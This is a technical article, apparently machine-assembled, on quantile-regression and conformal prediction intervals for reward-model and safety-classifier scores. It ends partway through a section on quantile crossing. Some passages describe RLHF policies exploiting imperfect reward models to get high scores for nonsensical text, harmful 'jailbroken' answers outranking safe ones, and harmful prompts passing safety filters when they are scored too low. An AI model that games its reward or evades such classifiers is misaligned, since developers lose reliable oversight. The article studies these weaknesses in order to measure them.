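# Quantile regression intervals for learned reward and safety scores, and how optimisation degrades them

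## Reward models, safety classifiers and prediction intervals

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score a response to a prompt. A safety classifier scores how likely a prompt or response is to be harmful. Developers of language models use both in place of people, who cannot read everything a model writes during training or deployment. Each score predicts a label, which is the judgement that a human or other trusted reference would give, and the prediction can be wrong. The score is a single number that doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. For example, a recipe and advice on drug interactions may both score 4.2, even if human ratings of the recipe are close together and ratings of the advice are spread across the scale.

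A prediction interval gives a lower and an upper value between which the label should fall with a stated probability, say 90%. Quantile regression can produce such intervals, and conformal prediction can correct them using held-out labelled data.

### Where the scores come from

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the model until its scores reproduce the picks. The link between score and pick is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

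$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the raters' actual choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses at a time. They then split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons.

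Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged 0. Raters never give labels on this scale, which makes it hard to check whether an interval contains the label.

The alternative to training on comparisons is regression on ratings. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes datasets that give each response an absolute score for attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The model learns to predict those scores by minimising the squared error, and a weighted sum combines the predictions into one reward. Dorka argues that comparisons discard the margin, so a good response that narrowly loses to a better one incurs the same kind of penalty as a terrible response.

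Safety classifiers usually get their score from the vocabulary of a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on prompts and responses that an in-house team had labelled as safe or unsafe. The model reads a list of harm categories and a conversation, and its first output token is "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that token is the score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the arithmetic. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a raw number (a logit) for each candidate, and with $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the two words,

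$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}).$$

A score between 0 and 1 can be a poor estimate of probability. The usual check is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an error of 0.0875 for its own guard model and 0.1384 for a competitor, Qwen3Guard, whose predicted probabilities therefore differed from the observed frequencies by roughly 14 percentage points on average.

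### What the scores decide

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model trains another language model, the policy. The policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

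where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from which training began, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and the estimate is simple: sample a response from the policy, add up the log-probabilities that each model assigns to its tokens, and subtract. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference costs $2.3\beta$ points of reward.

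The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a policy trained on the score alone may exploit the imperfections and produce nonsensical text with a high reward. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given distance from the reference policy, regardless of how good the score is where the policy ends up.

Best-of-n needs no training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

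Safety classifiers typically block whatever scores above a threshold. *OpenGuardrails* lets operators set that threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a more graded scheme on 970 prompts. Prompts with a harmfulness probability below 0.3 go straight to the language model, and the filter blocks those at 0.9 or above. For the prompts in between, the language model writes a response, and the filter releases it only if the response scores below 0.5. Classifiers that score a response as it is being generated need a further rule. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes an unsafe probability at every token but calls it "not yet a decision", because a single threshold fires on isolated spikes and a rule that waits for a long run of high values can never catch a harmful answer of three tokens.

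A middle band like the one from 0.3 to 0.9 makes a rough allowance for uncertainty, but it depends only on the score. A prompt scored 0.6 falls in the band whether the classifier was trained on thousands of similar prompts or none, and a harmful prompt wrongly scored 0.1 falls below the band and passes.

### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

The conditional quantile at level $\tau$ is the value below which a share $\tau$ of the labels falls, for a given prompt and response. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, define it as

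$$q_\tau(x) = \inf\{\, y : F(y \mid X = x) \ge \tau \,\},$$

where $X$ now stands for the whole input (prompt and response together), $Y$ for the label, and $F$ for the share of labels at or below $y$. Suppose that a great many people rate one response from 0 to 10, that 5% of them rate it below 3 and 5% above 8. Then the 5% and 95% quantiles are 3 and 8, and $[3, 8]$ is a 90% prediction interval. The miscoverage rate, written $\alpha$, is 0.1. In practice nobody has so many ratings of one response, so a model has to estimate the quantiles from scattered labels on many different inputs, which it does by minimising an asymmetric error called the pinball loss.

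Coverage is the share of labels that fall inside their intervals, and the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Marginal coverage is an average over all inputs:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

Conditional coverage makes the same demand of every input separately:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } x .$$

Suppose half of a system's prompts are about cooking and half are about medicines, and the intervals contain the label for 99% of the cooking responses and 81% of the medical ones. The average is 90%, so these are 90% intervals in the marginal sense, but they miss the label for 19% of medical responses, almost twice the stated error rate of 10%. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If nine tenths of the prompts were medical, the intervals would cover only 82.8% of the labels, even with the same coverage within each group.

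No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the known result that a method guaranteeing conditional coverage for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has no probability mass of its own. This is because a finite sample can never rule out that labels behave differently at that exact input. Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so prompts and responses are close to this case.

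Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, that coverage hold in every group making up at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs. A crude way to meet it is to raise the marginal guarantee from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha\delta$. In the example with two equal groups, 95% marginal coverage would be enough, because even if every miss fell among the medical responses, the misses would be 10% of that half. For groups as small as a tenth of the inputs, 95% coverage in each requires 99.5% overall, and such intervals are typically very wide. The paper's main theorem is that no method does essentially better than this if the groups can be arbitrary. Better results are possible for a restricted class of groups, which seems the realistic option for a developer who can specify in advance the kinds of prompt that matter.

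Coverage alone is also too easy to achieve. On a scale from 0 to 10, the interval $[0, 10]$ always contains the label but is useless. The second criterion is therefore sharpness, meaning how narrow the intervals are. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, rightly put coverage first and prefer the narrower intervals among those that meet the coverage target. Intervals with similar coverage can differ greatly in width. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues, intervals of constant width covered 91.4% of the outcomes at an average length of 2.91, while intervals whose width followed the local spread of the data covered 91.06% at an average length of 1.99.

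### Disagreement and ignorance

A label can be hard to predict for two quite different reasons. Raters may disagree about the response, as they might over a tasteless joke. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and a better reward model does not remove it. Or the model may know too little, for instance because the response is in a language that its training data barely contained. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data does reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, gives the standard decomposition of the variance, with $\theta$ for the parameters of the model:

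$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

If two reward models fit the training data equally well and both predict ratings with mean 5 and variance 4, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If instead one predicts a rating of 3 and the other a rating of 7, each with zero variance, the total variance is still 4, but all of it is epistemic.

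Disagreement among raters is substantial. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so two careful people would give different answers on more than a quarter of comparisons.

Fitted quantiles describe the first kind of uncertainty, and Dorka states that the method models only aleatoric uncertainty. A reward model that has learned that people disagree about a certain kind of joke will correctly give it a wide interval. Pan and colleagues, who also fit quantiles, therefore go too far when they read a wide interval as a sign that the model is confused. A more serious problem is that nothing in the fitting procedure forces the interval to widen on a response unlike anything in the training data.

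The same distinction separates a prediction interval from a confidence interval. Suppose 400 people rate one response, and their ratings are roughly normal with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 5.8 to 6.2, while a 95% prediction interval for the next person's rating runs from about 2.1 to 9.9. With 40,000 ratings, the confidence interval shrinks to a tenth of its width, but the prediction interval barely changes. The intervals that *RewardUQ* studies are like confidence intervals in that they bound an underlying reward, which the paper assumes is fixed. They are based on, for example, the spread of scores across several reward models trained in parallel. Such an interval can contain the underlying reward and still miss most individual labels, so checking a claim of 90% coverage requires knowing which of the two the interval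 is meant to cover.

### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Both quantile regression and conformal prediction carry the label "distribution-free", and they mean different things by it.

Quantile regression does not require assuming a shape for the distribution of labels. A model that predicts a mean and a variance and then builds an interval from a normal distribution will do badly when half the raters give a 1 and half give a 7. Quantiles can describe that distribution, or a skewed one. But quantile regression does not guarantee coverage. The estimates converge to the true quantiles for specific models, under regularity conditions, as the sample size goes to infinity. With a finite sample the fitted intervals may be wrong, and Romano and colleagues found that intervals from neural networks can fall well short of their nominal coverage.

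In conformal prediction, "distribution-free" means that the marginal coverage guarantee holds for any data distribution, any sample size and any underlying model, however poor. The method measures how far the labels in held-out data fall outside the fitted intervals, then widens or narrows the intervals accordingly. The guarantee also holds when the model assumes a normal curve, although the intervals may then be needlessly wide. A paper may call its quantile-based intervals distribution-free only because they assume no particular distribution, which does not guarantee how often they contain the label.

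The conformal guarantee has a price, and it is exchangeability. Data points are exchangeable if their joint distribution does not depend on their order. In the notation of *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024),

$$(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every permutation $\sigma$ (here a reordering, no longer the function above). Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) points out, but independence is not necessary. Pick one of two biased coins at random and toss it twice: the first toss carries information about the second, yet heads-then-tails is exactly as likely as tails-then-heads. What the guarantee needs is that the new data point could have been any one of the held-out points, so that its error is equally likely to take any rank among theirs.

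Responses sampled from an unchanged policy, on prompts from an unchanged source, can meet this condition. Responses sampled during RLHF may not, because training changes the policy so that it writes different, higher-scoring text. Pan and colleagues assume in their coverage theorem that the calibration data and the policy's new responses are exchangeable, but they also describe a policy that keeps moving away from the reward model's training data. Whether prediction intervals for reward and safety scores reach their stated coverage on ordinary data, where nothing is optimising against the score, is therefore a separate question from whether they keep that coverage under optimisation.

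## Choosing the label that the interval must cover

A developer can check coverage only against observed labels, so they must choose the label before fitting any quantiles. The "true reward" behind a Bradley-Terry score is unsuitable because nobody observes it.

### Why comparisons do not supply a label

Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score changes no comparison, and the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. For any function $c(x)$ of the prompt, the scores $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$ satisfy

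$$r'(x,y) - r'(x,y') = r(x,y) - r(x,y'),$$

so every comparison keeps its probability. Fixing one zero point for the whole model, as Ouyang and colleagues did, therefore does not remove the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls the zero level arbitrary for each prompt.

Suppose a developer claims that the interval $[2, 4]$ contains the true reward of some response with 90% probability. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot confirm or refute this claim, however many are collected, because adding 100 to the reward of every response to that prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. A true reward of 103 would therefore fit the data as well as a true reward of 3. Comparisons can test a claim about the difference in reward between two responses to one prompt. If the Bradley-Terry model holds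 and 73% of a large group prefer the first response, its reward is higher by about 1. Most preference data has only one choice per pair, which is enough to check the predicted probabilities but not the reward.

The missing level matters when someone compares scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models on human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 and split each prompt's squared error into one part for the differences between responses and another for the prompt's average. Without the second part, a model learns only differences, much like a Bradley-Terry model. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, dropping that part raised accuracy on pairs within a prompt from 75.3% to 76.1%. But when each model picked the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the model trained without the second part picked a set that raters had scored 0.118 points lower.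 High accuracy on comparisons is therefore not evidence that a score's level is right.

### Learning a distribution from comparisons

Some reward models learn a distribution of scores from comparisons, which seems to offer intervals without any ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) presents an early example. It addresses hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average probability of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count.

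This ranking can contradict the mean rating. Suppose students rate two answers, one of which describes a grant for low-income families. The 20% who need the grant rate that answer 10 and the other 0, while the remaining 80% rate them 4 and 5. The grant answer has the higher mean, 5.2 against 4.0, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the means from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

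Their alternative gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ and assumes normal distributions, so that

$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \mu'}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of evenly spaced values. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The model does not know which criterion applied. In the normal version, the share of variance that the response itself explained was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the mixture, so the method did detect the conflict.

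They also ranked responses by the 1% quantile of the learned distribution instead of its mean. With this ranking, the second version placed a harmful "jailbroken" answer above a safe one 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model.

A ranking of this kind does not depend on the zero point or the unit of the scale, but an interval does. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. If two responses have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.71, the first wins 84% of the time. Means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 7.1 also give 84%, but the 90% interval for the first response widens from 2.3 points to 23.

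The Bradley-Terry model avoids this only by assuming that a response's utility is its score plus random noise with one fixed distribution, so a 90% interval built from it would be about 4.1 points wide for every response. If raters compare responses by their average reward, their choices carry no information about spread. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that such comparisons stay the same under any change to the reward distribution that preserves its mean.

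Something other than comparisons has to fix the scale. Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of a yes and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1 .$$

Suppose 84% of raters put a response above 4 and 16% put it above 7. Then $z_1 \approx 1$ and $z_2 \approx -1$, so the standard deviation is about 1.5 and the mean about 5.5. This calculation still relies on the normal curve. In the experiments, the thresholds were also quantiles of scores from another reward model or a language-model judge, so the estimates are in that model's units, which have no direct meaning for a human rater.

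The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), drops the normal curve. It takes the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9, rescales them to sum to one, and treats the result as the distribution of a response's quality. With $S_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $S_r$ for that of the rejected one, training maximises

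$$P(S_c > S_r) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_r(j).$$

This formula depends only on the order of the nine scores, so replacing 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would not change the training loss. Moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from score $k$ to $k+1$ for the chosen response raises the objective by $\varepsilon\, p_r(k)$, which is never negative, so each comparison pushes the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1. A score of 7 from this model therefore does not predict that a person would give a 7.

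To anchor the digits, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds labels of bad, normal and good, and trains the model to put its probability on 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. This cut the expected calibration error over the three tiers from 10.62% to 5.18% on the RewardBench benchmark. That is decent evidence for reading "7 to 9" as "good", but the labels don't distinguish a 7 from an 8.

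Comparisons do not capture differences in how strictly raters score. A rater who marks everything one point lower than colleagues do makes the same picks, but such differences widen the distribution of ratings. A developer who has to collect absolute labels anyway to fix the scale may do better to fit the quantiles directly to those labels.

### Labels that can be observed

A developer can choose among at least five labels, and the same words, "90% interval", then make five different claims.

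| Label | What the 90% interval should contain |
|---|---|
| One rater's rating | The rating of the next person from the same pool |
| Mean of a panel | The average rating of a panel of the same size |
| Score from a stronger judge | The score that this particular model gives under this particular prompt |
| Score from a larger "gold" reward model | The output of that reward model |
| Checkable result | The outcome of a test, such as whether code runs correctly |

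Ratings by people are the most direct measure of human judgement and the most expensive. If the label comes from a stronger judge instead, the developer also has to state whether it is one sampled score or an average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for example, average ten sampled ratings from each of two closed models.

Scores from a weak judge cannot replace those from a strong one without calibration. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used GPT-5 as the reference on 4,961 prompts and a cheaper judge for most of the scoring, then computed 95% confidence intervals for each policy's average quality. Intervals from the cheaper judge's raw scores contained the reference value in none of 50 repetitions, while intervals from scores calibrated on a sample of GPT-5 labels contained it about 95% of the time. Because these intervals are for averages, they do not show how often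 an interval for a single response would fail. The reference value also comes from GPT-5, and people might disagree with both judges.

A gold reward model, which researchers use mainly as a stand-in for people in experiments, gives the same response the same score every time. There is therefore no disagreement to describe, and all the true conditional quantiles equal that score. Any width in the interval reflects what the smaller model has failed to learn. Checkable results are similar. In IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, each response either passes or fails. The interval from 0 to 1 always contains the outcome, so a calibrated probability is more useful for such labels.

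### The next rater and the panel mean

Suppose five people rate a response on a scale from 1 to 5 and give 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. The mean is 3.4. For simplicity, assume the whole pool of raters splits the same way, with 20% giving a 1, 20% a 2, 20% a 4 and 40% a 5.

A 90% interval for the next rater's score has to run from 1 to 5, because leaving out the 1s would reduce coverage to 80% and leaving out the 5s would reduce it to 60%. Covering the entire scale is correct for a response that divides raters this sharply.

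The mean of a new panel of five varies much less than a single rating. The standard deviation of one rating is 1.62, and dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives 0.73 for the mean. The interval $[2.2, 4.6]$ contains the new panel's mean about 92% of the time, but it covers only 20% of individual ratings because 4 is the only rating anyone gives within it. For a panel of 50, the 90% interval shrinks to about $[3.02, 3.78]$, which contains no whole number and so covers no individual ratings.

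Both kinds of interval are legitimate. The panel mean suits a developer who wants to know whether one policy is better than another on average. It suits a safety filter less well, since a few raters who find a response seriously harmful may matter more than the average. In either case, coverage is claimed for a particular panel size, so a coverage test has to use panels of that size.

### Rating datasets and whole-number scales

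Pan and colleagues fit their quantiles to one label from each of three public datasets:

- HelpSteer contains human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. In the validation split, one annotator rated each response, so an interval covers a single person's rating.
- UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by several language models. Its labels come from GPT-4, as *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) notes, and the overall score runs from 1 to 10.
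- PKU-SafeRLHF grades the severity of harm in a response as none, minor, moderate or severe, coded 0 to 3. People and a language model annotated it jointly.

An interval that covers 90% of UltraFeedback scores therefore covers GPT-4's opinions, and it would be wrong to report this as coverage of human judgement. Interval widths are also not comparable across the datasets. Judging by the errors that Pan and colleagues report for their simplest baseline, the labels have a standard deviation of roughly 1.0 in HelpSteer, 1.8 in UltraFeedback and 1.1 in PKU-SafeRLHF. An interval one point wide therefore spans about one standard deviation in HelpSteer but little more than half of one in UltraFeedback.

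All three scales are coarse, so their quantiles behave differently from those of the smooth distributions assumed in theory. Suppose that the ratings of a response from 0 to 4 have shares of 2%, 8%, 25%, 45% and 20%. The quantile is 3 at every level from just above 35% up to 80%, because 45% of the ratings are tied at 3. For an 80% interval, the 10% quantile is 1 and the 90% quantile is 4, and $[1, 4]$ contains 98% of the ratings. If one percentage point moves from rating 1 to rating 2, only 9% of ratings are at or below 1, so the 10% quantile jumps to 2 and the new interval, $[2, 4]$, contains 91%.

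Both intervals use the exact quantiles, and both cover far more than the nominal 80%, so over-coverage on a whole-number scale does not necessarily mean the fit is poor. Averaging several raters' scores makes the steps smaller. For example, the mean of three ratings from 1 to 5 can take 13 values instead of five.

### Evidence from language-model judges

Research on intervals for language-model judges is still limited (*Robust Conformal Consensus*, 2026). The most useful test so far is in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), where Sheng, Liu and colleagues had a language model rate texts from 1 to 5 and predicted an interval from the logits of the five rating tokens. The interval is meant to cover the human rating, not how much the judge's own score would vary if it rated the text again.

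For SummEval, a summarisation dataset with 1,600 samples, the label was the mean of three human ratings of one quality, such as fluency. For four reasoning datasets with about 200 samples each, the label was a rating of overall quality. Sheng and colleagues compared three judges and nine conformal methods on these datasets, with a target of 90% coverage. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

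The table gives their results with GPT-4o mini as the judge, for conformalized quantile regression (CQR, from Romano and colleagues) and R2CCP, which estimates probabilities for bins of the scale. An interval can be at most 4 points wide.

| Label | CQR: width | CQR: coverage | R2CCP: width | R2CCP: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, consistency | 1.15 | 94.2% | 0.69 | 90.9% |
| SummEval, coherence | 2.87 | 93.2% | 2.62 | 89.6% |
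| SummEval, fluency | 1.44 | 92.9% | 0.92 | 89.4% |
| SummEval, relevance | 2.09 | 90.9% | 1.97 | 89.7% |
| CosmosQA | 3.53 | 95.3% | 2.96 | 85.9% |
| DROP | 3.82 | 96.7% | 2.43 | 84.7% |
| e-SNLI | 3.04 | 96.6% | 1.75 | 84.0% |
| GSM8K | 3.53 | 95.7% | 2.15 | 85.1% |

On summaries, CQR and R2CCP both come close to the target coverage or exceed it, and their intervals for consistency and fluency are narrow enough to be informative. On reasoning, CQR reaches the target with intervals that take up most of the scale, while R2CCP falls short. Another method, CHR, reached only 73% coverage on CosmosQA.

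Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small reasoning datasets led to poor calibration. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because the conformal guarantee holds at any sample size when averaged over random splits, and chance variation over 30 splits is much too small to lower coverage from 90% to 73%. It seems more likely that some of the methods, as implemented, break a condition of the guarantee, for example by using the same data for fitting and calibration.

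Rounding the ends of the intervals to whole numbers recovered much of the shortfall in coverage. An interval such as $[2.2, 3.9]$ contains only one whole-number rating, 3, but rounding it to $[2, 4]$ adds 2 and 4. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, rounding raised the coverage of one method on e-SNLI from 86.0% to 95.5%, while the average width stayed at 1.91. Many of the missed ratings must have been just outside the intervals.

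The judge's score was a poor substitute for the human label. GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings differed from the human mean by 1.98 points on average, while the midpoints of the R2CCP intervals differed by 0.49. The rank correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.22 to 0.33, so most of the improvement came from correcting the overall level of the judge's scores. An interval for this judge's fluency score could always contain that score and still miss many of the human ratings.

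## Fitting conditional quantiles to reward scores

A developer who has labels on an observable scale, such as ratings from 0 to 4, can turn a reward model into a quantile model by changing its loss function from squared error to the pinball loss. The model then predicts a chosen quantile of the rating instead of the mean. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Koenker and Bassett.

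### The pinball loss

For a label $y$, a prediction $q$ and a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y - q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.8$, a prediction one point too low costs 0.8 and a prediction one point too high costs 0.2. The best single prediction is therefore high, but not arbitrarily high. With the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the costs are:

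| Prediction | Loss from labels above it | Loss from labels below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Every value from 4 to 5 is optimal. Raising the prediction by a small amount $h$ adds $0.2h$ to the loss for each label below it and subtracts $0.8h$ for each label above it. Between 4 and 5, four labels are below the prediction and one is above, so these changes cancel.

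The same argument works for any distribution. If $F(q)$ is the share of labels at or below $q$, and $F$ is continuous, then

$$\frac{d}{dq}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_\tau(Y-q)\big] = (1-\tau)F(q) - \tau\big(1-F(q)\big) = F(q) - \tau .$$

As $q$ increases, the expected loss falls while less than a share $\tau$ of the labels lie below $q$, and rises once more than that share do. Its minimum is therefore at $F(q) = \tau$, which is the definition of the quantile. At $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error and the median minimises it. On a whole-number scale, a range of values often minimises the loss, as in the table. The formal definition of the quantile picks the lowest of these values, 4, but a fitted model may predict any value from 4 to 5.

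The derivative of the pinball loss depends on whether a label lies above or below the prediction, not on how far away it is. A single wildly wrong rating therefore distorts the fit less than it would under squared error.

One label per response is enough because the model uses a single set of weights to minimise the average loss over many responses, so responses with similar features in effect pool their labels. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that the function with the lowest expected loss is the true conditional quantile at every input. That result assumes the whole population of labels and a model that can represent any function, and neither condition holds in practice.

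### When each response has several ratings

When a response has several ratings, the safe choice is to treat each one as a separate data point in the pinball loss. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two shortcuts that go wrong.

One shortcut is to replace each response's ratings with their median and train every quantile level on that number. The model then learns the spread of the median, which is much narrower than the spread of individual ratings. In the earlier example, 20% of raters give the response a 1, 20% a 2, 20% a 4 and 40% a 5. The median of 101 ratings is 4 about 96% of the time, so the 5% and 95% quantiles of the median are both 4. The resulting "90% interval" has zero width and contains only 20% of individual ratings.

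The other shortcut computes the quantiles of each response's ratings and fits the model to them with the pinball loss. At the 90% level, the model learns the 90% quantile of a noisy estimate of the 90% quantile, which is too high. Zhu and colleagues show that this bias shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of ratings per response.

They prefer to minimise the absolute difference between predicted and observed quantiles, which they justify when each response has many ratings, but reward data rarely has that many. The highest of five ratings on a continuous scale is on average at the 83% quantile, so matching the observed quantiles of five ratings would put the predicted outer quantiles too close to the centre.

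### Estimators on language-model embeddings

A language model turns a prompt and response into a vector of a few thousand numbers, called an embedding. The estimators below differ in how they compute quantiles from that vector.

A **linear head** gives each quantile level its own weights, $\hat q_\tau(x) = w_\tau^\top h(x) + b_\tau$, where $h(x)$ is the embedding. If the language model stays frozen, the developer computes the embeddings once and then solves a convex problem for each level, which has no bad local minima. However, the embedding must already contain, in linear form, whatever predicts the spread of the labels, and an embedding trained to rank responses may not. A larger language model may not fix this, since Tang, Yang and Song (2024) found in *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression* that model size and language understanding do not always improve regression on embeddings.

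**A network with many outputs.** One network can predict all the quantile levels from shared features. The developer can train a small network on frozen embeddings or fine-tune the language model as well. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B with 200 quantile outputs. On Amazon products, the predicted median missed the price by 16.9% on average, compared with 42.7% for the best method that used frozen embeddings. This gap probably overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because the embeddings came from a different language model. The training set also had 500,000 products, far more than most rating datasets.

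A **quantile regression forest** sorts the training examples into groups using yes-or-no tests on single features. For a new input, it takes the quantiles of the labels in the groups that the input falls into. Its predictions never leave the rating scale and are always in the right order. Bai and colleagues credit Meinshausen with proving that the method converges to the true quantiles under suitable assumptions. Forests are poorly suited to embeddings because a single coordinate of an embedding seldom means much by itself. The nearest-neighbour method also takes quantiles of training labels, but it uses the examples with the most similar embeddings. It was the 42.7% method in the test by Vedula and colleagues, who did not try forests.

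A network can also take $\tau$ as an extra input and return one number. Training draws a random level for each example, so the trained network can return any quantile. Averaged over all levels, the pinball loss is half the CRPS, a score for a whole predicted distribution, so this amounts to training on the CRPS. However, extreme levels get little training unless the developer samples them more often.

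Zhu and colleagues instead give each quantile level its own token, appending 99 special tokens to the text for the language model to process with it. Each level can then draw on different words, whereas separate heads all take the same final vector as input. On Airbnb listings with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average relative width of the 90% intervals fell from 7.4 to 3.9, but the CRPS-based skill score, where higher is better, went from 0.48 to 0.47. By that measure, the predicted distributions did not improve overall.

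For a developer with a few tens of thousands of ratings, regularised linear heads or a small network on frozen embeddings seem the sensible start, because more flexible models may give worse intervals even if they predict the median better. Bai and colleagues trained a network on six tabular datasets to predict the 90% quantile. When they trained all the layers, between 63% and 88% of new labels fell below the prediction, compared with 88% to 90% when they trained only the last layer.

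### Quantile crossing

The pinball loss does not force the fitted 90% quantile to exceed the fitted 10% quantile. For example, suppose two linear heads on a single feature $x$ are $\hat q_{0.1} = 1 + 0.5x$ and $\hat q_{0.9} = 3 + 0.1x$. If $x$ ranges from 0 to 4 in the training data, the 90% head is above the 10% head throughout that range. The heads cross at $x = 5$, and at $x = 6$ the 10% quantile is 4.0 while the 90% quantile is 3.6.

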